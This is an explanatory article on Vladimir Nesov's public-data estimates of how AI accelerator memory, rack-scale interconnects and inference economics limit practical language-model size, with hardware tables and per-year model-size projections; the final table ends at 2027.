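# Vladimir Nesov on AI accelerator hardware, rack-scale systems and model size

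## The chips, racks and model terms behind Nesov's estimates

Vladimir Nesov is a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Since 2024, Nesov has used public data on AI hardware to estimate how large a language model can practically be. Nesov's central claim is that this limit depends on how much fast memory one group of tightly connected chips has, because that memory governs the speed and cost of generating text.

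Nesov's estimates rest on public information rather than inside knowledge. Nesov's profile on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical work, lists no employer. In comments from spring 2025, Nesov cites a keynote by Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, giving the minute of the recording, and works out the size of a Meta training run from Meta's own announcement. Nesov expected to wait months for enough public data to tell whether training reasoning models would keep producing gains. Many of the hardware figures come from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the semiconductor industry. Anyone can therefore redo the arithmetic, but the results depend on the quality of the public information, and AI companies rarely publish the sizes of their models.

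### What a model keeps in memory

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The word "unbelievable", for example, might be split into three tokens. The model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers adjusted during training. The model combines them with each token to predict the next one. How much memory the weights take up depends on their number format. A trillion weights take up one terabyte (TB, a thousand gigabytes) in FP8, which uses one byte per weight, and half a terabyte in FP4.

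A dense model uses every weight to process every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model divides much of the network into blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model's total parameters are all its weights, all of which must be held in memory because the next token may go to any expert. Its active parameters are those that process a given token, and they determine the amount of computation. Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta announced in April 2025, has about 2 trillion total parameters and 288 billion active ones. Nesov attributes roughly 250 billion of the active parameters to the experts, so he describes the ratio between total and active parameters as 1:8 sparsity.

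Besides the weights, memory holds the KV cache, the "keys" and "values" saved for all the earlier tokens of a request, which the model uses to generate the next one. Meta's older Llama-3-405B has 126 layers, and for each token it saves 8 keys and 8 values per layer, each made up of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, that makes 126 × 16 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about half a megabyte per token. A request with 100,000 tokens of text therefore needs about 52 GB, and a dozen such requests would nearly fill the memory of a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, without counting the weights. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) point out in *Vera Rubin* that the cache grows in proportion to both the length of the text and the number of requests a system handles at once.

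A model handles a request in two phases. Asked to summarize a long contract, it first processes the whole contract together (prefill), then writes the summary one token at a time (decode). Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, describe prefill as heavy on computation and decode as bound by memory, because each decode step reads the weights and cache again to produce very little new text. Nvidia originally planned a separate chip for prefill, the Rubin CPX, with a cheaper kind of memory, because prefill leaves much of the speed of the expensive kind unused.

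Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the method behind reasoning models. The model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Each attempt is generated text, so RLVR relies on decode, as a chatbot does. A model is compute-optimal when its number of active parameters gives the best result for a fixed amount of pretraining computation. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. If the model is too large for that amount of computation, it trains on too little data, and if it is too small, it can't make full use of the data. Nesov judged Behemoth compute-optimal because Nesov estimated that a model of its shape needs about 35 trillion tokens of training text, and Meta had reported using more than 30 trillion.

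### Memory per chip and memory per scale-up world

The processor silicon of an AI chip comes in pieces called compute dies. A package, which most people call a chip, holds one, two or four of them alongside high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* describes HBM as vertically stacked memory chips with very wide data paths. Nvidia's B300 package, for example, has eight stacks of twelve 3 GB layers, for a total of 288 GB.

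Large models need many packages, and two kinds of network connect them. A scale-up network links a limited group of chips so closely that they can work almost as one large chip. Nesov calls such a group a scale-up world. A much slower scale-out network joins thousands of these groups. According to Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *Amazon's AI Self Sufficiency*, each H100 can send 450 GB per second inside its group and 50 GB per second outside it. On Amazon's Trainium 2 Ultra, bandwidth inside the group is nearly 26 times the bandwidth outside it. Engineers therefore keep the work that needs the most communication inside one group, above all tensor parallelism, in which several chips share a single matrix multiplication and must constantly exchange results.

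A writer who summarized Nesov's argument said the bottleneck was the HBM on each inference chip. Nesov replied that memory per scale-up world matters, not memory per chip. In Nvidia's Blackwell generation, for example, the nearly identical B200 and GB200 chips each have 192 GB of HBM. But Nvidia sells the B200 in servers of eight and the GB200 in racks of 72, so a GB200 rack has nine times the memory of a B200 server. A larger group can hold more weights and more KV cache, which makes long answers cheaper to generate. The writer had also applied the limit to active parameters, while Nesov applied it to total parameters.

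The number of chips linked in a group depends on the system design as well as the chip. Nvidia designed a system linking 256 Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, but Nesov notes that in practice everyone ended up with groups of eight. Nesov suspects the larger version never shipped because few customers were running long reasoning in 2022–2024.

The table below multiplies the number of chips in each group by the memory per chip and lists the result next to the maker's published figure. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* gives the memory per chip for GB200 and GB300. The figures for Rubin and Rubin Ultra come from Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *NVIDIA GTC 2025*. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, report that Google's Ironwood has the same memory per chip as GB200.

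| System | Chips × HBM per chip | HBM per scale-up world | Maker's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 server | 8 × 80 GB | 0.64 TB | 640 GB |
| Nvidia H200 server | 8 × 141 GB | 1.1 TB | 1.1 TB |
| Nvidia B200 server | 8 × 192 GB | 1.5 TB | 1.4 TB |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack | 72 × 192 GB | 14 TB | 13.4 TB |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack | 72 × 288 GB | 21 TB | 20 TB |
| Nvidia Rubin rack | 72 × 288 GB | 21 TB | 20.7 TB |
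| Nvidia Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack (2025 plan) | 144 × 1,024 GB | 147 TB | 365 TB, including processor memory |
| Amazon Trainium 2 Ultra | 64 × 96 GB | 6 TB | 6 TB |
| Google Trillium (TPUv6e) pod | 256 × 32 GB | 8 TB | 32 GB per chip |
| Google Ironwood (TPUv7) pod | 256 × 192 GB | 49 TB | 1,770 TB for 9,216 chips |

The small gaps in the Blackwell rows arise because Nvidia lists about 180 GB per chip for the B200 server and 186 GB per chip for the GB200 rack, slightly less than the stacks contain. Nesov therefore gives both 1.4 and 1.5 TB for the B200 server. Nesov usually rounds the GB300 and Rubin racks to 20 TB.

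Two of the newer figures can be checked independently. An NVIDIA specification for a data center with 40,000 Rubin chips lists 12 petabytes of HBM, or 300 GB per chip, which is consistent with 288 GB given rounding. For Rubin Ultra, Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW* reports 365 TB of "fast memory" per rack. That total includes the slower memory attached to the rack's ordinary processors, which Patel and colleagues put at 218 TB, leaving 147 TB of HBM.

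Trillium is the clearest case for Nesov's correction. It has the least memory per chip in the table, well under half that of an H100, but its pod holds almost thirteen times as much memory as an H100 server.

### What Nvidia's rack names count

"NVL" refers to NVLink, Nvidia's scale-up network, and the number after it used to be the number of packages in the group. In March 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the company would count compute dies instead. The first Rubin system, with 72 packages of two dies each, became NVL144. It used Oberon, the same rack design as the GB200 NVL72, and had the same number of packages and the same memory as GB300, so the higher number did not mean a larger group. The planned Rubin Ultra system, with 144 packages of four dies each in a larger rack design named Kyber, became NVL576. Because of this change in counting, Nesov avoided the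 word "GPU", finding "compute die" and "chip" or "package" less ambiguous.

Nvidia then returned to counting packages in its product names. Chu and colleagues date the reversal to late December 2025, just before the company confirmed the name Vera Rubin NVL72 at the CES trade show. Two old labels now have new meanings. In March 2026, Patel and colleagues listed Rubin Ultra as NVL72 in one Oberon rack and as NVL144 in one Kyber rack. NVL576 now refers to eight Oberon racks joined by optical links, with 576 packages instead of 144. At 1,024 GB per package, that would be 590 TB, four times the total for the NVL576 described a year earlier. Nesov's 2025 comments use the older sense.

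The Rubin Ultra hardware has become uncertain too. On 30 June 2026, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Shilov, 2026) relayed a report that Nvidia had dropped the four-die package over manufacturing concerns. A week later, SemiAnalysis claimed that the Kyber rack had slipped to 2028. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) attributed the reported delay to problems with the midplane, the large circuit board that joins the rack's compute and switch units. Nvidia denied the delay and said its roadmap had not changed, according to *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026). The Chinese-language article *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料* (龙) adds that SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to sell many more Oberon racks to fill the gap.

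The 147 TB in the table therefore comes from a 2025 plan and is probably too high. In 2026 Nesov lowered it to 110 TB, assuming stacks of twelve layers instead of sixteen. If the two-die package also has half the original memory, which is a guess, a Kyber rack would hold about 74 TB and an Oberon rack about 37 TB.

### Why equal memory can perform unequally

The GB300 and Rubin racks hold the same amount of HBM, but a Rubin package is designed to read its memory at 22 TB per second, against 8 TB for GB300, so one full pass takes about 13 milliseconds instead of 36. In February 2026 Chu and colleagues expected the first shipments to fall a little short, at around 20 TB per second. Decode spends most of its time reading memory, so the extra bandwidth matters a great deal. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports early tests on engineering samples in which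 a Rubin rack delivered five times as much performance per dollar as a GB200 rack with the same number of packages. The Rubin rack's faster processors and larger memory also account for part of that gain.

The layout of the links is harder to put into a single number. In Nvidia's racks, every chip connects to a set of switches through which it can reach any other chip directly, forming an all-to-all network. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium connect each chip by cable only to its immediate neighbors, without switches, in a grid that wraps around at the edges, called a torus. A message to a distant chip has to pass through the chips in between. Trainium 2 Ultra arranges its 64 chips as 4 × 4 × 4, so the farthest chip is six steps away, two along each axis. Patel and colleagues note that the links along one axis run at half the speed of the others. In a full Trillium pod, a flat grid of 16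 × 16 chips, the longest route is sixteen steps.

MoE models are awkward to run on a torus. In each MoE layer, the router may send any token to an expert on any chip, and the results must then travel back. Each trip is short with switches, but on a torus the trips compete for the links between neighboring chips, and the chips may have to wait.

In exchange, a network without central switches is easier to extend, and Google has linked TPUs across racks since 2017, long before Nvidia sold a 72-chip rack. Ironwood's full configuration has 9,216 chips, but Nesov's 49 TB counts only the 256-chip version. How much that memory increases speed depends heavily on how well engineers divide the model among the chips. Patel and colleagues write that Trillium was painful for novices, but they considered its performance for the money unbeatable for teams that divided their models well.

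## Why long reasoning is cheaper on larger groups of connected chips

### The training argument of December 2024

When Nesov wrote about scale-up worlds in December 2024, he was concerned with training. A training run processes text in minibatches and updates the weights once after each, using the average of the corrections its chips have computed. Past some size, a larger minibatch barely improves the update, so the run gets fewer useful updates from the same text.

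Adding chips tends to increase the minibatch. If each group of chips holds its own copy of the model, every group needs at least one sequence of text. If the groups form a pipeline, each holding a few layers, sixteen stages need about sixteen sequences in progress, or some stages sit idle. Tensor parallelism uses more chips on the same sequence. Nesov argued that only tensor parallelism reduces the minibatch, and that it is practical only inside a scale-up world.

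Nesov's example was Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s in 2,000 servers of eight. Each minibatch held 2,000 sequences of 8,000 tokens, or 16 million tokens. Meta could easily have made the minibatches larger but not smaller, so Nesov suspected that they were already too large. By the same arithmetic, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would need minibatches of at least 100 million tokens. A Trainium 2 group has the computing power of 10 to 40 H100s, depending on the version, which would lower the minimum minibatch size by a factor of 1.3 to 5. A GB200 rack has the power of about 180 H100s, which would lower it by a factor of 22.

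The arithmetic is sound, but the suspicion that 16 million tokens was too many is harder to support. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), each minibatch for most of that run held 15,360 sequences of up to 4,000 tokens, or about 60 million tokens. DeepSeek thus chose a minibatch nearly four times the size of Meta's while using an eighth as many chips, even though its hardware allowed a much smaller one. V3 is an MoE model, though, and may tolerate larger minibatches than a dense model like Llama.

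### Why decode needs many requests at once

By spring 2025, Nesov based the argument mainly on decode because of reasoning models. Nesov expected a typical request to that year's models to generate about 50,000 tokens while keeping about 100,000 tokens of KV cache in memory.

In each decode step, the chips read the weights and the KV cache from HBM, and the computation for a single token is tiny compared with this reading. The system therefore handles many requests together, reading each weight once and using it for every request in the batch that needs it. Each step gives every request one new token. Each request has its own KV cache, so the requests don't share cache reads as they share weight reads.

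In *token economics*, jianyuh (2026) estimates that a good batch contains about 300 requests times the model's sparsity, the point where computing takes as long as reading. Sparsity matters because each expert sees only a fraction of the batch. jianyuh gets 2,400 requests for DeepSeek's model by counting 32 of its 256 experts as active. The technical report gives 8 active experts, which would raise the figure to 9,600.

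The caches of all those requests have to fit in HBM along with the weights. For example, a model with a trillion weights in FP8 and the same cache per token as Llama-3-405B would need 52 GB of cache for each request of 100,000 tokens. After loading the weights, a B200 server has 536 GB left, enough for 10 requests. A GB200 rack, with the same memory per chip, has 12.8 TB left, enough for 246. Both systems take about 24 milliseconds to read their full memory. In that time the server produces 10 tokens with 8 chips, and the rack produces 246 tokens with 72 chips, which is 2.7 times as many per chip. For a model with 405 billion weights, the advantage falls to 1.4 times, because the weights take up less of the server's memory.

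Model design can reduce the memory the cache needs. Zhao and colleagues compressed V3's cache to 70 KB per token, about a seventh of Llama's, so the same 100,000 tokens need 7 GB.

A bigger batch makes tokens cheaper but doesn't make any one answer arrive sooner. The model has to generate an answer's tokens one at a time, or up to about four at a time with speculative decoding, in which the system predicts several tokens using little compute and the model checks them together. Speeding up an answer therefore requires each pass through the model to take less time, which tensor parallelism makes possible. Nesov expected expert parallelism, which places different experts on different chips, to help too when a model uses many experts per layer at once rather than the usual two. Both kinds of parallelism depend on fast links between chips.

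Speed matters even more in RLVR, where the model learns from its own attempts. At 50 tokens per second, an attempt of 50,000 tokens takes about 17 minutes. If each training step waits for its attempts to finish, three months allow about 7,800 steps, or half as many at half the speed. More servers of the same kind would add attempts to each step without adding steps. Nesov says in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that slow attempts on older hardware lead to larger batches and fewer training steps. A company can partly avoid this limit by starting new attempts before it has finished learning from the old ones, but the model then learns partly from the attempts of an earlier version of itself.

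A large model needs many users for the same economic reasons. It occupies many chips, which cost the same per hour whether busy or idle. On fewer chips, it runs more slowly and has less room for caches. Nesov concluded that serving a model cheaply at a given speed requires some minimum number of users. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), DeepSeek ran decode on units of 144 chips, with each chip producing an average of 1,850 tokens per second, or about 266,000 for the whole unit. If each user receives 50 tokens per second, the unit needs more than 5,000 requests in progress at any moment.

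### The Hopper "bug" and a test of the fix

In spring 2025 Nesov described Blackwell as a one-time improvement that essentially fixed "a bug" in Nvidia's two earlier generations, Ampere and Hopper. When a reader asked what the bug was, he said that groups of eight chips had become too small for the models that were compute-optimal by then. Blackwell's 72-chip rack solved the problem and was already about large enough for the models that companies could train on $30 billion Blackwell systems, so Nesov doubted that the still larger Rubin Ultra rack would help as much.

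Nesov also predicted that the prices of larger models would probably collapse, with reductions by late 2025, and that companies would shift Hopper chips to training experiments and the smallest models. At least one family of large models did become much cheaper around then. ModelPricing's *Anthropic Claude API Pricing* lists Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, and its successor Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at $5 and $25. This is weak evidence for the Blackwell explanation because Anthropic has not published the models' sizes or costs, and Nesov thought Opus 4.5 probably ran on Google's and Amazon's chips.

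SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* offers a more direct test, comparing the 72-chip rack with eight-chip servers whose chips are nearly identical. The 22 May 2026 test ran DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with the same structure as V3, in FP4 with about 1,000 input and 1,000 output tokens per request. Both systems used separate chips for prefill and decode, as well as multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding. Throughput counts input and output tokens together.

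| Tokens per second per user | GB200 rack, tokens per second per chip | B200 servers, tokens per second per chip | Throughput ratio | B200 cost per token ÷ GB200 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15 | 1.01 |
| 60 | 11,017 | 9,185 | 1.20 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 6,781 | 3,047 | 2.23 | 1.96 |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 4.39 | 3.87 |
| 150 | 1,922 | 583 | 3.30 | 2.91 |
| 200 | 432 | 332 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
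| 250 | 186 | 193 | 0.97 | 0.85 |

The advantage comes mainly from the rack's faster links between chips. R1 has about 60 MoE layers, and in each one the chips exchange data twice, once to send it to the experts and once to return the results. Each chip can send 900 GB per second inside the rack, compared with 50 GB per second between B200 servers. At around 125 tokens per second per user, the rack spread the experts over 32 chips and overlapped most of the communication with computation, while the B200 setup kept each set of experts within eight chips. At the highest speeds, the rack also used only eight chips for the experts, and its advantage disappeared. The 4.39 figure is approximate because the nearest GB200 measurements listed are at 91 and 164 tokens per second, and the value for 125 is read from the curve between them.

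The links mattered a great deal in this test, but memory was plentiful, so it covers only half of Nesov's argument. R1's weights take up about 340 GB in FP4, so a B200 server could hold four copies, and the requests were around 2,000 tokens long instead of 100,000. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* comes closer to testing memory. It compares two racks with the same number of chips, the same links and the same memory bandwidth. Both ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. GB300 has 1.5 times the memory and 1.5 times the FP4 computing speed, but it delivered up to 2.83 times the throughput per chip, at 27 tokens per second per user. SemiAnalysis attributes the gain beyond 1.5 times to an arrangement of the model that didn't fit in GB200's memory. The faster computing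 must account for some of the total gain, but it can't easily explain all of it.

Enlarging the group is a one-time fix, but serving costs could fall steeply again without a larger group. The early Rubin tests by Ibarra and colleagues, also on R1, suggest this.

### The DeepSeek-V3 objection

A reader doubted that memory per scale-up world was a major constraint, because DeepSeek served V3 across many servers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a decode unit of 320 chips in 40 servers, with 25.6 TB of memory by the reader's count. In each layer, every chip holds just one expert, so it has few weights to read. Sixty-four of the chips hold the expert that every token uses and spare copies of the busiest others. Tokens travel between servers over InfiniBand, a scale-out network. Later units of 144 chips in 18 servers worked the same way.

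In a 2026 exchange with another commenter, Nesov accepted that this works and can even be economical, but called it much worse than serving the model from one large group. Every token must cross between servers at every MoE layer. To limit this traffic during training, DeepSeek allowed each token to reach experts in at most four servers. According to Zhao and colleagues, a token whose eight experts sat in eight servers would cross the slow network eight times. With the experts in four servers, it crosses only four times, and the faster links inside each server then distribute the data. Nesov added that the data sent per token grows with a model's active parameters, so the problem is worse for larger models.

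Nesov therefore treats the limit as an incentive to keep models smaller, not as a hard cap. Doubling a model's size makes it somewhat smarter, but if the larger model no longer runs efficiently on the available systems, serving it might suddenly cost three times as much. That gives a company good reason to stop short of that size. A company whose model is already too large to serve efficiently has less reason to avoid making it even larger. Nesov also thinks a model that spans a few groups of chips should be fine, and that problems start when it needs many.

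DeepSeek's engineers provide the best support for this reply. Zhao and colleagues calculated the fastest possible decode if each chip holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts, and each of the 7,000 numbers that represent it takes one byte on the way out and two on the way back:

3 bytes × 32 × 9 × 7,000 ÷ 50 GB per second ≈ 121 microseconds

The system alternates between two batches, so that one computes while the other communicates, and each layer takes twice the communication time. Over 61 layers, that is 14.8 milliseconds per token, or at most 67 tokens per second. With the links of a GB200 rack, the same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens per second. Both figures are theoretical, and multi-token prediction made DeepSeek's actual generation 1.8 times as fast, but the ratio between them shows how much the slower network reduces speed.

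The formula also supports Nesov's point about larger models. A model twice as wide and twice as deep as V3 would have roughly eight times its active parameters, about 300 billion. It would send twice as much data per layer and have twice as many layers, which would lower the ceiling from 67 to 17 tokens per second. Smaller batches would shorten the transfers, but fewer requests would then share the cost.

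The penalty depends heavily, however, on the speed a company wants. In the R1 benchmark, the servers cost almost the same per token as the rack at 25 tokens per second, and more than three times as much only near 125. Nesov's threefold figure is an illustration, and it fits fast reasoning much better than slow work in bulk. Traffic also grows more slowly than computation. In the example above, it quadruples while computation grows eightfold. The objection rules out a strict limit on model size, which Nesov was not claiming, but leaves a strong reason to keep large, fast models within a few groups. A company may still decide that a better model is worth the extra cost, so this incentive is weaker evidence about any particular model than a cap would be.

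### What input and output tokens cost

Group size matters much less for input tokens, because prefill processes many tokens of the same request each time the chips read the weights, even with few users. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) analyzes a model like DeepSeek-V3.2 on 16 Nvidia H20 chips. With 64 requests in a batch, decode performs about 11 operations per byte read from memory, and prefill about 1,000. The cost of input therefore depends mainly on active parameters and hardly at all on total parameters. Nesov ties the cost of output to the size of the KV cache per token and the average length of the text. For big models, Nesov estimates that an output token costs two to three times as much as an input token, or more, rising as the text gets longer.

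Most tokens are input. Nesov cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, where input made up 98% of the tokens processed by Claude Sonnet 4.5. At that model's list prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, input would bring in about 91% of the revenue, ignoring discounts for repeated text. Larger groups of chips can therefore make long reasoning much cheaper but do little to reduce the input charges that make up most of a customer's bill.

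In 2026 Nesov used this reasoning to estimate the price of a much larger model in 2028, with 240 trillion total and 7.9 trillion active parameters. Nesov started from the price of Claude Mythos 5, a model in Anthropic's most expensive line, at $10 per million input tokens. Nesov assumed that Mythos 5 has 1.3 trillion active parameters, so the 2028 model would need about 6 times as much computation per token.

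Cheaper computation offsets part of that. A Rubin compute die performs 3.5 times as many FP4 operations per second as a GB200 die. But a Rubin rack draws 225 kW instead of 140 kW for the same number of dies, and Nesov guessed that a data center of a given power would cost 20% more. These make each die's time about 1.9 times as expensive, so each operation becomes about 1.8 times cheaper. Dividing 6 by 1.8 gives 3.3, so the input price rises from $10 to about $33. Nesov set the output price at five times that, or $165, assuming the company would adjust the maximum text length to keep the ratio.

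The starting price is right for Mythos 5, which ModelPricing lists at $10 for input and $50 for output, but the line's current price is lower. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives $8 and $40, a 20% cut that CloudZero dates to 9 November 2026 and describes as the first change since June. Starting from $8, the same calculation gives about $27 for input and $133 for output. CloudZero also says that the cost of a finished task at maximum effort roughly doubled from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, which has the same prices as Mythos 5.2. With prices down by a fifth, that implies about 2.5 times as many tokens per task, so the price per token is a poor guide to what a customer pays for long reasoning.

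The profit margin is the weakest part of the estimate. Nesov thought Anthropic's gross margin on Mythos 5, the share of the price left after the cost of serving, might be above 70%, a guess based on the price of Opus 4.6. Multiplying the price by 3.3 assumes the same margin in 2028. At exactly 70%, serving a million input tokens would cost $3 today and about $10 for the 2028 model, so a company that accepted a 50% margin could charge $20. Nesov acknowledged that the real price could be lower than $33.

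## How Nesov estimates the largest practical model

In Nesov's estimate, the computation used for pretraining determines the best number of active parameters, and memory determines how many total parameters a company can practically use. Inactive weights improve a model without adding to the computation per token, so Nesov expects companies to keep adding them until doing so slows decode. jianyuh gives nearly the same rule but bases total parameters on a single scale-up world, while Nesov allows a few.

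### Active parameters from pretraining compute

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. The total computation, C, is therefore

C = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For the largest models of 2026, Nesov assumed a 300-megawatt system, such as 200,000 H100s, running for three months at 40% of its top speed. That gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. Nesov also assumed that a model with 8x sparsity does best with 120 training tokens per active parameter. If N is the number of active parameters,

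1.3 × 10²⁷ = 6 × N × 120N = 720N²

so N is about 1.3 trillion, and the model trains on about 160 trillion tokens. At 8x sparsity it has about 10 trillion total parameters.

The figure of 120 tokens per parameter combines two sources. Meta's report on Llama 3 405B suggests about 40 for a dense model. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, trained MoE models at many levels of sparsity, and Nesov read from their plots that the best ratio is three times as high at 8x sparsity (120) and six times as high at 30x (240). He also read from them that a model with 8x sparsity does as well as a dense model trained with three times the computation. But the largest budget in these experiments was 10²¹ operations, less than a millionth of the 2026 figure. Abnar and colleagues also found that when two models predicted text equally well, the sparser one tended to do worse on reading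 comprehension, so the gain may be smaller for some uses.

One commenter disputed the fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. The best-known scaling law, Chinchilla, puts the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter regardless of the amount of computation. In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained about 1,000 models and fitted a different law, Farseer, in which the best ratio rises steadily with computation. On runs outside the fitted range, including a 25-billion-parameter model, Farseer's predictions were off by 0.5% on average and Chinchilla's by 2.7%. Nesov replied that ratios of 120 and 240 are already far above 20, and that he expected the ratio to stay roughly stable "merely on priors". The commenter answered that Chinchilla's errors on the Farseer data follow a clear pattern, which suggests that the law has the wrong shape.

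The commenter has the better evidence that the ratio rises, though nobody has shown how far the trend continues. Nesov puts the Farseer experiments at no more than 3 × 10²¹ operations. Either way, the effect on model size is moderate, because active parameters vary inversely with the square root of the ratio. Doubling the ratio to 240 would reduce the 2026 model from 1.3 trillion active parameters to about 1 trillion.

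### How much memory the weights can fill

Prediction error alone gives no reason to stop at 8x sparsity. Abnar and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of computation, models kept improving as they became sparser. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, found the same in models with up to 98% of their parameters inactive. They then asked which model would be best given four B200 servers for five days. The sparsest models used the chips too inefficiently to finish training in time, and a less sparse model was best. Nesov's limit concerns serving rather than training, but hardware sets that practical limit too.

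Nesov's rule of thumb is that weights should fill at most half of the HBM in the one or few scale-up worlds that serve a model, leaving the rest for KV cache. Suppose weights take up a share w of the memory and KV cache fills the rest. Each decode step reads all the memory once and produces a number of tokens proportional to 1 − w, so the cost per token is proportional to 1/(1 − w). When weights fill half the memory, a token costs twice as much as it would if the memory held only KV cache. At three quarters it costs four times as much, and at nine tenths, ten times. Cutting the share from a half to a quarter lowers the cost by only a third.

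In FP4, the 2026 model's 10 trillion weights take up 5 TB, which fits easily in half of a GB200 rack's memory (about 7 TB). In FP8, they take up 10 TB and need two GB200 racks.

Every limit Nesov calculates depends on this factor of two. Nesov had earlier assumed FP8 for the largest models, reasoning that companies would accept higher costs for better quality. A commenter objected that, according to SemiAnalysis, most leading AI companies had stopped running FP8 by February 2026. Nesov's mid-2026 limits assume FP4, and Nesov notes that FP8 would halve them. These limits are slightly too high, because a company usually keeps extra copies of the weights that every token uses, which take up memory.

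### How many racks can work in sequence

In mid-2026 Nesov worked out how many scale-up worlds "a few" could mean. Each rack can hold some of the model's layers, and the racks can form a pipeline, so that tokens cross the slow network only when they move between racks instead of at every layer. But each pass through the model takes longer, because the racks handle a request one after another.

Nesov set a target of 80 tokens per second and assumed that speculative decoding produces three tokens per pass, so a pass can take 3/80 of a second, or 37.5 ms. Let t be the time the chips need to read all their HBM, with half of it holding weights and half holding cache. A request going through N racks waits for every rack to read its weights, which takes t/2 each time. Only one in N requests is active in a given rack at any moment, so each rack reads just 1/N of its cache, and over all N racks this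 adds another t/2. The whole pass takes

N × t/2 + t/2 = (N + 1) × t/2

For this to stay within 37.5 ms, N + 1 can be at most 75 ms divided by t. A GB200 rack takes 24 ms to read its memory, and 75/24 is 3.1, so the limit is two racks. If half the memory holds weights and each weight takes half a byte, each terabyte of HBM allows a trillion parameters.

| System | Time to read HBM | Most systems in sequence | HBM per system | Limit on total parameters in FP4 |
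|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 20 ms | 2 | 0.64 TB | 1.3 trillion |
| H200 server | 30 ms | 1 | 1.1 TB | 1.1 trillion |
| GB200 rack | 24 ms | 2 | 14 TB | 27 trillion |
| GB300 rack | 36 ms | 1 | 20 TB | 20 trillion |
| Rubin rack (Oberon) | 13 ms | 4 | 20 TB | 83 trillion |
| Rubin Ultra rack (Kyber) | 13 ms | 4 | 110 TB | 442 trillion |
| Feynman, first year (8 Kyber racks) | 16 ms | 3 | 590 TB | 1,700 trillion |
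| Feynman, second year (8 Kyber racks) | 14 ms | 4 | 740 TB | 2,900 trillion |

Feynman is Nvidia's planned generation after Rubin, and its figures are guesses. Nesov rounded the memory figures separately from the limits, so the columns don't multiply exactly.

GB300 has a lower limit than GB200 because Nesov assumes that each rack's memory is always full, and Nvidia increased the memory by half without making it faster to read. One full GB300 rack takes 36 ms per pass, as long as two full GB200 racks, and a second GB300 rack would bring the total to 54 ms. GB300 isn't worse hardware, since a company could leave a third of each rack's memory empty and get the same result as with GB200.

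The limits also change in jumps, because the number of racks must be a whole number. A target of 85 tokens per second would cut the GB200 limit to 14 trillion, and a target of 60 would raise it to 41 trillion. Three tokens per pass is also optimistic. DeepSeek achieved 1.8, and at that rate two GB200 racks would generate at most 50 tokens per second. Nesov's calculation leaves out delays from computation and networking, and he expected a real speed of about 60 tokens per second where the formula gives 80.

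Nesov's estimate for GPT-4.5 shows how needing too many small systems limits a model's speed. OpenAI released the model before it had enough GB200 racks to serve it. Nesov estimated that the largest training runs for 2025 models used 6 × 10²⁶ operations, which gives 900 billion active and 7.2 trillion total parameters. He thought GPT-4.5 was probably about that size. Its weights in FP4 would then take up 3.6 TB, or 47% of the memory of five B200 servers. Each pass would read the weights in all five servers and a fifth of each server's cache, which takes about 68 ms. Even with three tokens per pass, the model couldn't exceed 44 tokens per second. Nesov added that if GPT-4.5 ran faster than this, it may have been smaller.

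### From 10 trillion parameters to 1.4 quadrillion

Nesov applied the same method to each year from 2023 to 2031. The table compares the model size that would make the best use of each year's pretraining with the size limit set by the hardware expected to serve the model.

| Year | Pretraining operations | Active parameters | Total parameters | Sparsity | Hardware limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
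| 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.17 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 8x | 1.3 trillion |
| 2024 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 0.53 trillion | 4.2 trillion | 8x | 1.1–1.3 trillion |
| 2025 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 0.9 trillion | 7.2 trillion | 8x | 27 trillion |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 8x | 20–27 trillion |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion | 8x | 83 trillion |
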